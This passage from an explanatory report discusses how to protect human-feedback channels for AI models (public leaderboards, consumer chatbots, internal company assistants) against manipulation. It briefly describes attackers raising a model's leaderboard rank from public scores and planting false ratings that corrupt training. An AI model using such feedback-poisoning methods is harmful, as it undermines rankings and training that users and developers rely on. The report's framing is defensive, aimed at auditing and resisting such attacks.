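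Secrecy offers only partial protection, since the attacker in Min and colleagues' simulation could still raise a model's rank using only the public scores. Delaying publication stops attackers from following votes as they arrive, but they can still use old records to plan.

Publishing conversations also makes people hold back, because strangers might read what they write. Termignon and colleagues believe this is why compar:IA receives relatively few questions about confidential work. They exclude any conversation in which they detect personal data, about 5% of the total. An operator can avoid much of this problem by publishing the votes without the prompts.

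### Three configurations

The right settings depend on what the channel is for and who could gain by corrupting it. These are reasonable starting points for three common cases, but nobody has tested them as complete systems.

| Setting | Public leaderboard | Consumer chatbot | Company's internal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rate | Anyone, with optional login | Any user, but only tested accounts affect training | Employees, through the company login |
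| Weight of one rating | Equal, with a daily cap | Capped by account and topic | Equal per person, with experts deciding specialist questions |
| Speed | Weekly updates | Weeks for training, hours for urgent reports | Same day for checked corrections, slower for training |
| Publication | The method and all votes, after a delay | Statistics for everyone, records for approved auditors | Totals for staff, without names |

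A public leaderboard exists to produce a ranking that people trust, so it should publish more data than any other feedback channel. That includes the votes its filters removed and a random code for each account, so that auditors can look for coordinated voting. Optional login, which LMArena was planning in May 2025, would keep the site open to privacy-minded visitors. The operator could then calculate the ranking twice, once from all votes and once from only the votes of accounts that have passed its tests. If the two rankings differ by more than chance would explain, the operator should delay the update and investigate. Updating weekly, as compar:IA already does, leaves time for this.

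A consumer chatbot needs more protection because a false rating can affect answers on topics that nobody rated. The company also has less reason to publish raw ratings, since outsiders can't repeat the training and the conversations are private. It should instead publish how it uses feedback, what share of ratings it excludes in each language and how many planted false ratings got through its latest test. Approved auditors could examine the records themselves. Reports of dangerous answers should reach a person within hours, whoever sends them, because a reviewer can check a report without trusting its sender.

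Users are easiest to identify when the assistant is internal to a company, because the employer already knows who works there. The main weakness is the small number of ratings. If 2,000 employees use the assistant and 1% of them rate an answer each week, it gets 20 ratings a week, and one enthusiastic team could supply most of them. Treating each complaint as a support request makes more sense than training on the totals. If the assistant misstates the travel policy, for example, the person responsible for the policy can correct the source document that day.

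Employees may also hesitate to criticise a tool that their manager chose. The company should hide raters' names from managers but let a small security team trace ratings if an insider or someone using a stolen account starts corrupting the data. Termignon and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for professional users, with selected participants, explicit consent and stricter access, but had not yet built it.
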